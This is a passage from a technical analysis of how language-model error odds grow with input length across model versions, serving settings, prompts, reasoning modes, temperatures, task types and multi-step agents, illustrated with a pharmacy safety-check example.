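
| Older and newer version | Score to 128K, older | Score to 128K, newer | Loss to 1M, older | Loss to 1M, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 25.8% | 8.5% |
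| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 77.8 | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 45.6 | 43.5 | 37.5% | 36.5% |

The newer version lost less in all seven cases, including the two GPT steps, though the Gemini and DeepSeek differences are small enough to be chance. Old multipliers don't always err on the high side, so they can't be assumed safe for a safeguard. Opus 4.7, which ATLAS did not include, is a counterexample on MRCR, and the document tests below contain another.

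### Predicting one version from the last

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* includes RIKER results for several pairs of successive model versions at 32K and 128K tokens, so the carryover can be tested directly. For each pair, the table compares the newer version's observed error rate at 128K with a prediction, made by applying the older version's odds multiplier between the two lengths to the newer version's error rate at 32K.

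| Older and newer version | Multiplier, older | Multiplier, newer | Predicted error rate at 128K, newer | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5, 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 28.0% | 14.2% |
| GLM 4.6, 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax M2, M2.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 9.2% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, V3.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 61.4% | 61.6% |

The Llama prediction is almost perfect. DeepSeek's observed rate is less than two points above the prediction, but that makes it a fifth higher than predicted. Both GLM predictions are far too high.

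MiniMax is the most dangerous case for a safeguard. M2.1 made fewer errors than M2 at 32K (4.0% against 4.8%), so a short test would have suggested a modest improvement. At 128K it made more errors (14.4% against 10.7%), over 50% more than M2's multiplier predicts. The multiplier for invented answers also rose, from 1.3 to 2.0.

These multipliers are somewhat noisy because the study picks the best temperature separately for each length, and typical scores at 32K vary by about 2 points between temperatures. If M2.1's baseline error rate had been 5.5% instead of 4.0%, its multiplier would have been 2.9, so the size of the MiniMax change is uncertain. The GLM change is probably real, because a similar adjustment leaves GLM 4.5's multiplier at 3.6, well above GLM 4.6's 2.3.

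A model's weakness at a given length can also carry over to the next version while the error multiplier changes. GLM 4.6 and 4.7 both collapsed at 200K tokens, so the first collapse would have given an analyst good reason to test the second model at that length. But the error odds at 200K were 23 times those at 32K for GLM 4.6 and only 4.8 times for GLM 4.7, so the older multiplier would have been far too high for the newer model.

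Five pairs are too few to estimate how often a multiplier carries over, but they do show the size of the errors to expect. The newer multiplier was between 0.4 and 1.7 times the older one. An analyst who applies a multiplier of 2.7 to an untested version should therefore treat a range of at least 1.1 to 4.5 as plausible.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model's errors can also change when its version name doesn't, because the name covers only the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), not the software and chips that run them or any compression applied to them.

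Changing only the chip type makes little difference to accuracy. The RIKER study compared seven models on Nvidia and AMD servers at 32K tokens and found gaps of 0.24 to 0.94 points. The gap was 0.61 points for GLM 4.5 at 128K and 0.31 for Qwen3 Coder 480B at 200K. Rates of invented answers differed by up to 2.6 points between chip types, but two servers with the same Nvidia chips also differed by 2.4 points on one model, so most of that difference is ordinary variation between runs.

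Small gaps between scores can affect a multiplier when the baseline error rate is low. GLM 4.5 scored 97.01% at 32K on Nvidia servers and 97.40% on AMD servers. At 128K, it scored 87.32% and 86.71%, respectively. If all four scores were measured at the same temperature, the odds of an error rise by a factor of 4.7 on Nvidia and 5.7 on AMD between 32K and 128K. A difference of that size between two model versions is therefore not enough to show that the curve changed.

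Software can have a much larger effect, as the DeepSeek V3.1 fault on the AMD servers shows. At temperature 0, the model's rate of invented answers on those servers was 14.4% at 32K and 7.7% at 128K. This gives an odds multiplier of 0.5, as if longer inputs made the model safer. Replacing the 32K baseline with the 6.4% measured on Nvidia servers raises the multiplier to 1.2. The researchers suspect the serving program, vLLM, because the AMD servers ran a copy from October 2025 and the Nvidia servers ran one about two months newer. They had previously seen DeepSeek V3.1 differences in the opposite direction, which disappeared once they used the same software version. They did not rerun this case to confirm the cause.

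Compression had a moderate effect. Vendors often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs faster, and the study tested Qwen3 235B in its ordinary form and an 8-bit version. The multiplier from 32K to 128K was 2.3 for the ordinary form and 2.0 for the 8-bit version. From 32K to 200K, it was 4.0 and 3.4. Users of a commercial service usually cannot see whether the vendor has changed the precision or the software.

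A company that hosts an open model can record the software version, chip type and precision next to every multiplier, and rerun the test when one of them changes. A company that buys access from a vendor has only the model name and sometimes a dated version label. It can rerun a fixed set of short and long questions to detect a change, but this won't identify the cause.

### Why the curve moves

Some causes of a change in the curve can be identified before any test. Claude Opus 4.5 lost text to window overflow at 256K tokens and beyond, while Opus 4.6 accepts 1M tokens. The larger window alone would make the newer curve flatter, and it probably accounts for a good part of the drop in loss from 25.8% to 8.5%. The analyst can separate the effect of the window from other changes by comparing the versions only at lengths that fit in both windows.

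The length of the training texts is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues note that 128K is the longest input still within or near the lengths used to pretrain most of their models, pretraining being the first and largest stage of training. That fits the GPT-5 results, where the versions are alike up to 128K and differ beyond it. OpenAI could have trained the later versions on more long inputs, but it has not published enough detail to confirm this, and changes in how the models reason would produce the same pattern.

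Position encoding may also change between versions. In the common rotary method, the model rotates a token's internal numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. To offer a longer window than the model trained on, developers can rescale these angles so that distant positions resemble familiar ones, and they often then train the model a little more on long texts. A new version with a different rescaling could have a different curve. Liu's masking test, in which unfamiliar gaps between positions probably caused a small model's loss of accuracy, supports the general idea. None of the version pairs here changes only the position encoding, so the size of its effect on a multiplier is unknown.

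Versions can also differ in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. DeepSeek V3.2 replaced V3.1's full attention with a sparse form, which reads only a selected part of the earlier text for each token. Despite this large design change, the loss up to 1M tokens in ATLAS was nearly the same, 37.5% for V3.1 and 36.5% for V3.2, although both models scored so low beyond 128K that a difference would be hard to see.

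Two of the steadiest models up to 200K in the RIKER study, Qwen3 Next 80B and Qwen3 30B, are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. The study suggests this design may help on long inputs, but its own results cast doubt on that. Qwen3 Coder 30B has the same total and active size as Qwen3 30B, and the two scored within a point of each other at 32K. At 200K, Qwen3 30B's error odds were 1.9 times its baseline odds, while Qwen3 Coder 30B's were 2.6 times its own. The most likely difference between them is training, which Alibaba focused on programming for the coding model.

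Release notes usually list a new context window, a new tokenizer or a withdrawn thinking mode, and any of these changes means the curve has probably moved. They seldom include enough detail about the training data to predict the new curve. For the Qwen pair, only a test at the longer lengths would have shown the difference.

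## Checking the effect of prompts, reasoning effort and sampling settings

A company that stays on one model version can still change its length-degradation curve by rewording the instructions, raising or lowering the reasoning effort, or choosing another temperature. For each of these changes, the analyst has to check whether the old length multiplier still applies.

### Shifts and slope changes

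A new setting may change the error odds by the same factor at every length. The whole curve then shifts but the multiplier stays the same, so the analyst only has to remeasure the nominal error rate. If the setting helps more at some lengths than at others, the slope changes and the old multiplier is wrong.

In the pharmacy example, the original prompt gives an error rate of 4% at 8K tokens and 10% at 128K, an odds multiplier of 2.7. Suppose the chain tries two new prompts, and both halve the error rate at 8K:

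| | Error odds at 8K | Error odds at 128K | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (shift) | 0.020 (2%) | 0.054 (5.2%) | 2.7 |
| Prompt B (slope change) | 0.020 (2%) | 0.111 (10%) | 5.4 |

An analyst can't distinguish these prompts by testing at 8K. If all the records are long, the analyst would use the old multiplier to predict about 1.0 injury a year for either prompt, but Prompt B would cause 2.0, the same as the original.

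Even 500 questions per test may be too few to separate the two cases. Suppose Prompt B gets 10 wrong at 8K and 50 wrong at 128K. Its multiplier is twice the original's, but the difference would have to be about 2.4-fold to be significant under the standard-error formula used for model versions. Adding questions at 8K is again the most efficient remedy.

### Making the model recite the evidence first

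*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, which padded short problems with irrelevant text, also tested a remedy. The model copies out the relevant passages in one call, then solves the problem from those passages alone in a second call. The table compares this with asking directly, and the multipliers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and task | Prompt | Accuracy, shortest input | Accuracy, longest input | Odds multiplier |
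|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics, 0 to 26,250 tokens of padding | Direct | 70.6% | 35.5% | 4.4 |
| | Recite first | 76.2% | 66.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, RULER QA2, 4K to 128K | Direct | 71.2% | 63.2% | 1.4 |
| | Recite first | 73.2% | 65.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, RULER QA1, 4K to 128K | Direct | 90.4% | 88.2% | 1.3 |
| | Recite first | 92.2% | 88.2% | 1.6 |

RULER is a benchmark of long-input tasks, and its two QA tasks ask questions about a set of documents. Recitation changed the slope for Mistral, shifted the curve for GPT-4o on QA2, and helped GPT-4o only on shorter inputs on QA1. The GPT-4o differences are weak evidence because its scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 questions per length, and with that many questions a 2-point gain could be chance. Mistral's 31-point gain on the longest input is far larger than chance would explain, but much of it is already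 present at 3,750 tokens of padding. Measured from that length instead of from no padding, the multipliers are 1.8 for the direct prompt and 1.2 with recitation.

Recitation keeps the long input out of the solving step, so any remaining length effect should come mainly from the copying step. The method therefore fails when the model copies badly. The researchers left open models' RULER results out of the paper because failed recitations made those models score lower than they did with the direct prompt. In the pharmacy, if the recitation skips the allergy line, the second call can't recover it. An analyst who adopts the method should measure two error rates: how often the copied passages omit the allergy, which needs a length multiplier, and how often the model misjudges a complete set of passages, which probably doesn't.

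### Wording and placement

Adding a single sentence to a prompt made a larger difference than this in December 2023. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* reports that the addition raised the model's accuracy at finding an individual sentence in its 200K window from 27% to 98%. Simon Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, quotes the added text, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which went at the end of the prompt as the start of the model's reply. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* attributes the low score to the model's reluctance to answer from one sentence, especially one that looked out of place.

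The change cut the error odds more than a hundredfold, so a curve measured with the first prompt would have mostly shown when the model declined to answer. Both figures are averaged over the whole context window, so they don't show whether the curve shifted or changed slope. They also come from the model's own vendor.

Few published tests vary both the prompt and the input length, and most of those change the order of the prompt rather than its wording. *LongReason* (2025) put the question either before or after the background text, at lengths from 8K to 128K. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways on short inputs, but its performance fell significantly on long ones when the question came first. The order therefore changed the slope of the curve, which would not have shown up in a test using only short inputs. The models are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

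Two other studies show why the placement of instructions might matter more as inputs grow. *MGAL* (2026) gave models a long document with missing sentences and a list of candidates to fill the gaps. Moving the instructions and candidates to the beginning or middle raised accuracy on gaps near them and lowered it on distant ones. In a longer document, more of the text is far from the instructions wherever they are placed. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), repeating the task description just before the final question recovered part of the accuracy that models lost over long conversations. A company that stated the task only at the top would probably see a steeper curve than one that repeated it.

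Placement can also have opposite effects on different models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same block of up to 160 rules to follow while writing an essay, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or in the user's message. With 160 rules, compliance was 6.6 points higher for Claude Haiku when the rules were in the user's message, but 8.7 points lower for Gemini Flash. In curves fitted to compliance as the number of rules grew, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message shifted the "knee", where compliance drops away, from about 82 rules to about 46 for Gemini Flash and from 98 to 104 for Claude Haiku. The number of rules is not the same as context length, but these results suggest that the best placement for one model may not be the best for another.

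### Reasoning effort

Some models let the user set how much they reason before answering. In ATLAS, Huang and colleagues found that models using reasoning lost less of their score on long inputs. Averaged from the published scores, the loss from the 128K to the 1M scope is 19% for the 15 reasoning models and 32% for the other 11. An analyst might conclude that switching on reasoning flattens a model's curve.

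The comparison can mislead because the two groups contain different models, which vary in training and window size as well as in reasoning. The reasoning group includes the strongest commercial systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, while all 11 entries in the non-reasoning group are open-weight models, several of them older or smaller. GLM-4.7, which lost 60%, ran only without reasoning, so its loss counts against the non-reasoning group and there is no run with reasoning to compare it with.

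Three models ran both with and without reasoning, which removes most of these differences. Their average loss is 27% with reasoning and 26% without. The table shows each pair. Its last three columns use only the retrieval, fact-combining and multi-step reasoning tasks, and the average beyond 128K is calculated as for the GPT-5 versions.

| Model | Reasoning | Combined score lost | Average score, 8K to 128K | Average score, 128K to 1M | Rough odds multiplier |
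|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | On | 23% | 85.3 | 51.9 | 5.4 |
| | Off | 20% | 70.9 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5 | On | 31% | 64.5 | 31.4 | 4.0 |
| | Off | 25% | 48.5 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | On | 27% | 62.4 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| | Off | 32% | 60.4 | 42.1 | 2.1 |

Reasoning raised every score in the table, but for Qwen and GLM it helped much more on shorter inputs. Qwen gained 14 points up to 128K and 4 points beyond it, so its multiplier doubled. If an analyst measured Qwen's multiplier with reasoning off and applied it to the short-input score with reasoning on, the predicted score beyond 128K would be 31 points short of perfect. The actual score is 48 points short, and underestimating the shortfall is the dangerous kind of error for a safeguard.

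Part of the convergence between the two modes at the longest lengths may come from window overflow, because reasoning can't recover text that the test program has cut. A company whose inputs fit in the window might therefore see a smaller change.

Kimi's multiplier on these tasks is the same with and without reasoning. Its smaller combined loss with reasoning comes mostly from the application tasks, such as question answering and code, where it lost 42% with reasoning and 53% without. The effect of reasoning on the slope therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and three pairs are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

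Whether a model reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that each require a model to learn something new from the input, such as the legal system of an invented country. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 21.2% at low effort, so high effort lowered the odds of error by about 13%. GPT-5.2 gained little from higher effort and did worse with it on several kinds of task. At every effort level, models solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer.

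That pattern is only weak evidence for a shift. Dou and colleagues grouped the tasks by their natural length, so the longer inputs also belong to different tasks. The length scale is also unclear, because they report a drop of more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between inputs under 15K and inputs over 120K, but their summary of the benchmark gives a maximum input of 65K tokens. A task also counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, about 17 on average, and scores near 20% leave little room to see a change in slope.

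### Temperature and endless repetition

Setting the temperature to 0 did not consistently reduce invented answers in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios*, which used its RIKER method to test temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, temperature 0 gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 42, and a higher temperature did better in the other 48. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54. Companies often use this setting for factual work because they expect less randomness to mean fewer errors.

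The study presents the second result as evidence that temperature 0 can increase invention for most models, but the result compares temperature 0 with three higher settings. If temperature had no effect, one of the higher settings would come out best about 75% of the time, and here one did so only 53% of the time. Temperature 0 is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that hasn't tested its own model, though it isn't always the best.

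Temperature usually had a small effect on accuracy, and the effect shrank on long inputs. At 32K tokens, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was typically about 2 points, though it reached 8 to 9 points for a few models. At 200K, most gaps were below 2 points. The effect was larger on questions that combine several documents, where GLM 4.6 had a gap of 11.9 points at 128K.

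A setting changes the odds multiplier if it affects scores at the baseline length but has little effect on long inputs. Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.8% at 32K at its best temperature and 7.9 points less at its worst. Its best score at 128K was 58.3%. If temperature made little difference at 128K, the multiplier is 4.0 from the better baseline and 2.4 from the worse one. For DeepSeek V3.1's invented answers, temperature seems to have had a similar effect at both lengths. As it rose, the rate went from 6.4% to 8.4% at 32K and from 7.7% to 9.8% at 128K, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 at each length. The two sets of runs used different servers, so this comparison is rough.

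Temperature had a much larger effect on endless repetition, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the limit on reply length. At 32K, most models did this rarely or never. On longer inputs it became common at temperature 0:

| Model and length | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.1% | 10.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| MiniMax M2.1, 128K | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
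| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.3% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

According to the study, a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely next token, so once a repeating pattern becomes likely, the model keeps repeating it, while some randomness breaks the loop. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. They also counted every reply that hit the length limit as a loop, which would include any long but sensible answer.

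Counting repetition loops as errors can inflate a multiplier. Suppose the pharmacy's model never loops at 8K but loops at 128K as often as Qwen3 Next does at 200K. Including the loops with the 10% of wrong answers gives an odds multiplier of 4.2 at temperature 0 and 3.2 at temperature 1.0, compared with 2.7 when loops are excluded. A multiplier can't describe the loop rate, because the rate at the 8K baseline is zero. Loops belong on the event tree's separate branch for cut-off replies, with a rate measured at each length.

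### Settings to freeze and record

None of these settings reliably produces a pure shift, so the analyst should assume that a change to any of them alters the slope until a test at both the baseline and the longest length says otherwise. A multiplier should carry a record of the following:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, including the number of rules and the place of the question and instructions relative to the document |
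| Steps | Every call the system makes, such as a recitation step, with the context length of each |
| Reasoning | The mode and effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens per answer at each length |
| Temperature | One value, used at every length and in the deployed system |
| Reply limit | The maximum reply length, and whether the error rate includes replies that hit it |

The temperature entry rules out curves that use the best temperature at each length, as the headline RIKER results do.

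Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, set their own reasoning length, so the company can fix the effort level but not the number of reasoning tokens. The analyst can still log that number in normal use. If it falls on long inputs while the prompt and model version stay the same, the multiplier needs retesting.

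## Checking whether a curve carries over between tasks, and to agents

Even with the version, prompt and settings frozen, a multiplier may hold only for the task the analyst fitted it on, because one model's errors can grow several times faster on one task than on another as context grows. Agents add to their own input as they work, so their context length grows with the number of steps, and an analyst can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

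### One model, several rates of decline

ATLAS has the widest evidence because it scores seven abilities separately for each model. With lengths beyond 128K tokens included, GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its score on question answering and nothing on learning from examples. GPT-5.2 lost 59.2% on question answering and 46.4% on retrieval, but still scored 98 out of 100 on learning from examples. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 78.7% on question answering and 31.1% on reasoning. Across the 26 models, retrieval and question answering were the most fragile, and code understanding declined least for most models. Huang and colleagues suggest that code questions rely more on local structure than on evidence scattered through the input.

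The names of these abilities can mislead an analyst looking for a match. In the question-answering test, a model receives a large collection of passages and must return the identifiers of the relevant ones. A reply gets no credit if it misses any required passage, and the model never has to answer the question. The pharmacy's allergy question is question answering in the ordinary sense, but answering it takes a judgement that may rest on one line.

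### What a relative drop measures

Each percentage compares two averages of a model's scores, one over lengths from 8K to 128K and one over lengths from 8K to 1M. Both averages weight each stretch of the curve by the number of tokens it covers. The second average includes the first stretch, so it understates how low the scores fall on long inputs. Removing that stretch, as for the GPT-5 versions earlier, gives GPT-5.2's average beyond 128K:

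| GPT-5.2 | Retrieval | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 8K to 128K | 88.2 | 74.9 |
| Average score, 8K to 1M | 47.3 | 30.5 |
| Published relative drop | 46% | 59% |
| Average score, 128K to 1M | 41.8 | 24.6 |
| Rough odds multiplier | 10 | 9 |

Question answering has the larger relative drop, but the odds multipliers are about the same. The relative drop measures lost correct answers, but a risk model needs the growth in wrong answers. Converting to odds is reasonable because both tests mark each reply as right or wrong, though the conversion uses averages over many lengths.

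Performance on a task that is very easy for a model can look stable when it isn't. If a score falls from 99 to 98, the relative drop is only 1%, but the odds of an error roughly double. With 100 questions at each length, that is one extra mistake, which a statistical test can't distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2's score of 98 on learning from examples therefore shows that errors stayed rare, but the error rate could still have changed with length.

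A model's curve can also look stable on a task it does badly, particularly if guessing earns points. The code test combines multiple-choice questions with requests for a software fix. Suppose a model can answer 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so it scores 40%. If it has to guess every answer on long inputs, it still scores 25%. The relative drop is only 38%, although the model can no longer answer any of the questions without guessing. GPT-5.2 scored only 41 on code at lengths up to 128K, so its score had little room to fall.

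Window overflow also affects some tasks more than others. In the question-answering test, losing one passage can turn a correct reply into a wrong one. In the test of learning from examples, the model labels a new item after seeing a large block of labelled examples, and if the program cuts half of them, the rest may still show the model what to do. Part of Claude Opus 4.5's 78.7% drop on question answering probably comes from passages it never received. When inputs fit in the window, differences between tasks should be smaller than ATLAS reports at 1M.

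### Finding one fact and combining several

The RIKER tests stay within the models' supported lengths, so they give a cleaner comparison. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) reports that Qwen3 Coder 480B scored about the same on single-document and multi-document questions at 32K tokens. At 200K, it got 81.7% of the single-document questions right and 60.7% of the multi-document ones. Over that range, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 2.9 for single-document questions, which require finding one fact, and 8.7 for multi-document questions, which require combining several.

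An analyst can test whether a curve carries over between the two tasks the same way as between versions. Multiplying the multi-document error rate at 32K by the single-document multiplier of 2.9 predicts an error rate of about 18% at 200K. The observed rate was 39%. Testing only at short lengths would not have revealed this gap, because the two tasks started with about the same error rate.

A fixed number of facts per question can't explain the gap. If a question needs *k* facts and the model finds each one independently, its accuracy should equal its single-fact accuracy raised to the power *k*. The two accuracies imply a *k* of about 1 at 32K and about 2.5 at 200K. Longer RIKER inputs contain more documents, and their questions probably require the model to combine more of them. Part of the 8.7 therefore comes from growth in the task itself, and the analyst should keep that part only if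 the company's own questions grow in the same way.

As context grows, a model's odds of inventing an answer can rise at a different rate from its odds of missing a fact. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, the odds of inventing an answer rose by a factor of 2.7 between 32K and 200K tokens, close to the increase in its odds of missing a single fact. For GLM 4.6, the odds of inventing an answer rose about 30-fold, while the odds of missing a single fact rose about 12-fold. An analyst therefore can't measure one of these failures in a model and infer the other from the ratio between them in a different model.

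The padding test by Dhara and Sheth should avoid that growth in the task. On the odds scale, its results for SQuAD's single-passage questions and HotpotQA's multi-document questions also differ:

| Odds multiplier, 256 to 2,048 tokens | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The multipliers are similar for the two models and very different for the two tasks, which supports assigning a multiplier to each type of task. With 200 questions, the SQuAD changes are small enough to be due to chance. The HotpotQA figure is less reliable than it looks, because the fixed evidence window may have left out one of the facts. The two models also come from the same family, and 2,048 tokens is a quarter of the pharmacy's baseline length.

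Dhara and Sheth offer a formula for the difference. It assumes that a model spreads its attention evenly, so the evidence receives a share equal to its length *s* divided by the total length *L*. The probability of correctly answering a question that needs *k* pieces of evidence is then proportional to (*s*/*L*)^*k*. The formula correctly predicts that HotpotQA declines faster, but it greatly overestimates the decline. Between 256 and 2,048 tokens, the evidence's share falls to one-eighth of its initial value, so GPT-4.1's accuracy on SQuAD should have dropped from 63.5% to about 8%, but it dropped only to 57.0%. Models clearly don't spread their attention evenly, so an analyst shouldn't use the formula to calculate a multiplier.

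### Whether tasks fall into classes

If tasks fell into a few classes that decline at similar rates, a company could measure one multiplier per class. In ATLAS, Huang and colleagues ranked the 26 models on each ability up to 128K and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two abilities put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Retrieval, fact-combining and reasoning correlate with one another at 0.79 to 0.86. Question answering, learning from examples and memory correlate with those three at 0.69 to 0.87. Code correlates with retrieval at only 0.07 and with reasoning at 0.17, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. These correlations suggest one class for code and one for everything else.

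The classes do not hold for rates of decline. Scores on retrieval and learning from examples correlate at 0.80 across models, yet GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score on the first and stayed near the maximum on the second. Scores on question answering and learning from examples correlate at 0.77, yet GLM-5 lost 80.6% on one and nothing on the other. A group of models that ranges from weak to strong will rank similarly on most tests, so these correlations do not show whether two abilities decline at the same speed as inputs grow.

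Huang and colleagues' own grouping does somewhat better. They class retrieval, fact-combining and reasoning as foundational abilities, and question answering, learning from examples, code and memory as applications. For each group, the table gives the rough odds multiplier between the average score up to 128K and the average beyond it.

| Model | Foundational | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
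| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5, reasoning on | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The top three models have similar results on applications. But the applications score averages learning from examples, where performance can stay flat, and question answering, where it can collapse, so a multiplier of 1.6 may describe neither. The other five models decline less steeply on applications than on foundational abilities, but Kimi K2.5 declines more steeply, so an analyst who generalized from the five would be wrong about Kimi.

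Subject matter is also a poor basis for grouping tasks into classes. In CL-bench, where models have to learn new material from the input, Dou and colleagues found that models did much better at applying explicit legal rules than at giving legal advice, with a gap of more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. Pooling task types into one curve can mislead too. The benchmark's hardest category, which asks models to find patterns in data or work inside a simulation, has an average solve rate of 11.8% and an average input of 16.7K tokens. Tasks that apply specialist knowledge have higher solve rates and average 8.3K tokens. A curve fitted to both would slope downward even if length did no harm.

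The evidence supports narrower task classes, based on how many pieces of the input an answer depends on and what happens if the model misses one. The pharmacy would need one multiplier for an allergy recorded on a single line and another for a reaction the model must connect to a drug named elsewhere. A direct test would calculate the odds multiplier for every model and task, then check whether multipliers vary less within a class than between classes. A high correlation between two tasks' multipliers wouldn't be enough, because one could consistently be three times the other.

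### How agents decline as they take more steps

An agent reads a file, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each action adds text to its context. Its task also gets longer in another sense, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two effects with nine models and 10,664 runs. The study used four artificial tasks, and a program checked every answer:

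- In Ledger, the agent updates several account balances and reports one of them.
- In Refchain, it follows a variable through a series of assignments and reports the last value.
- In Cipher, it applies a series of edits to a short string.
- In ToolQA, it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time, so it can't plan the route in advance.

For the first three tasks, Mittal varied how the agent received the same operations, with 2 to 32 operations per run. The natural version gave one instruction per turn and kept the whole history. The compressed version used the same turns but kept only a recent window of the history and a summary of the current state. The version Mittal calls padded gave every operation in a single turn, with no filler text. The slopes below are changes in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubles.

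| Version | Slope | Error odds per doubling | Error odds from 2 to 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | × 1.6 | × 5.8 |
| Compressed | −0.69 | × 2.0 | × 16 |
| Padded | −0.40 | × 1.5 | × 5.0 |

Success was highest in the natural version at every number of steps. Shortening the history made the decline significantly steeper. Putting everything into one turn lowered success from the start but left the slope almost unchanged. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not context length.

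The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. The steeper decline in the compressed version shows that shortening a history can hurt, but the window may have removed information that the agent needed. None of the three versions isolates length by adding irrelevant text while keeping the steps fixed. Thirty-two short operations probably fill no more than a few thousand tokens, so the experiment can't show what happens at 128K. The natural result does show that success can fall steeply at lengths where a document curve would still be almost flat.

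ToolQA, the most realistic of the tasks, produced the largest declines:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. The 13% for Qwen2.5 72B would then be 2 successes out of 15, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 38%. The fall from 87% is far too large to be chance. Mittal didn't test the compressed or padded versions of ToolQA, so the result can't separate the effect of steps from the effect of length. The models are also small or old, so an analyst shouldn't apply these rates to current agents.

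### The geometric law and its limits

Mittal fits the decline with a geometric law. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*^*H*. This law had a better AIC (a standard score for comparing fits that penalises extra parameters) than a straight line or a cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The law fits Mittal's other results less well. If *r* were constant, Qwen2.5 72B's 87% at 8 steps would imply 76% at 16, but the observed figure was 13%. Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, so *r* isn't constant. Mittal also projects success rates from an average *r* of 0.61, including 42% for tasks of 8 steps and 24% for tasks of 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 42% at 8 steps would need an *r* of about 0.90, so these projections shouldn't go into a risk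 model.

*seqBench* (2025) reports another departure from the law: when a problem needed a longer sequence of actions, models broke the rules more often even in the earliest steps. If each step had a fixed, independent chance of failure, the number of steps remaining wouldn't affect the first few. An analyst therefore can't predict success on long tasks by measuring the per-step success rate on short ones and raising it to a higher power.

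The decline also depends on how later steps rely on earlier ones. Among the three tasks that Mittal ran in all versions, Refchain had the flattest decline for the strongest models, and Cipher had the steepest for every model. In Refchain, only the last assignment to the variable determines the answer, so an earlier mistake may not matter, whereas in Cipher one wrong edit makes everything after it wrong. Two agents that both take 32 steps can therefore have very different chances of failure, just as two questions about the same document can.

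### How a document multiplier misreads an agent

Suppose the pharmacy chain builds an agent that checks a patient's history one entry at a time. Suppose also that each step adds about 4K tokens and has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, regardless of context length. After 2 steps, the context holds 8K tokens and the failure rate is 2%. After 32 steps, it holds 128K tokens and the failure rate is 27.5%.

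An analyst who plots the agent's failures against context length gets an odds multiplier of about 19 at 128K, although length has no effect. Applied to the pharmacy's single-question check, which has a 4% error rate at 8K, that multiplier predicts 44% errors at 128K instead of the measured 10%. Applying the document multiplier of 2.7 to the agent's 2% failure rate is more dangerous for a safeguard, because it predicts a 5.2% failure rate at 128K, less than a fifth of the true rate.

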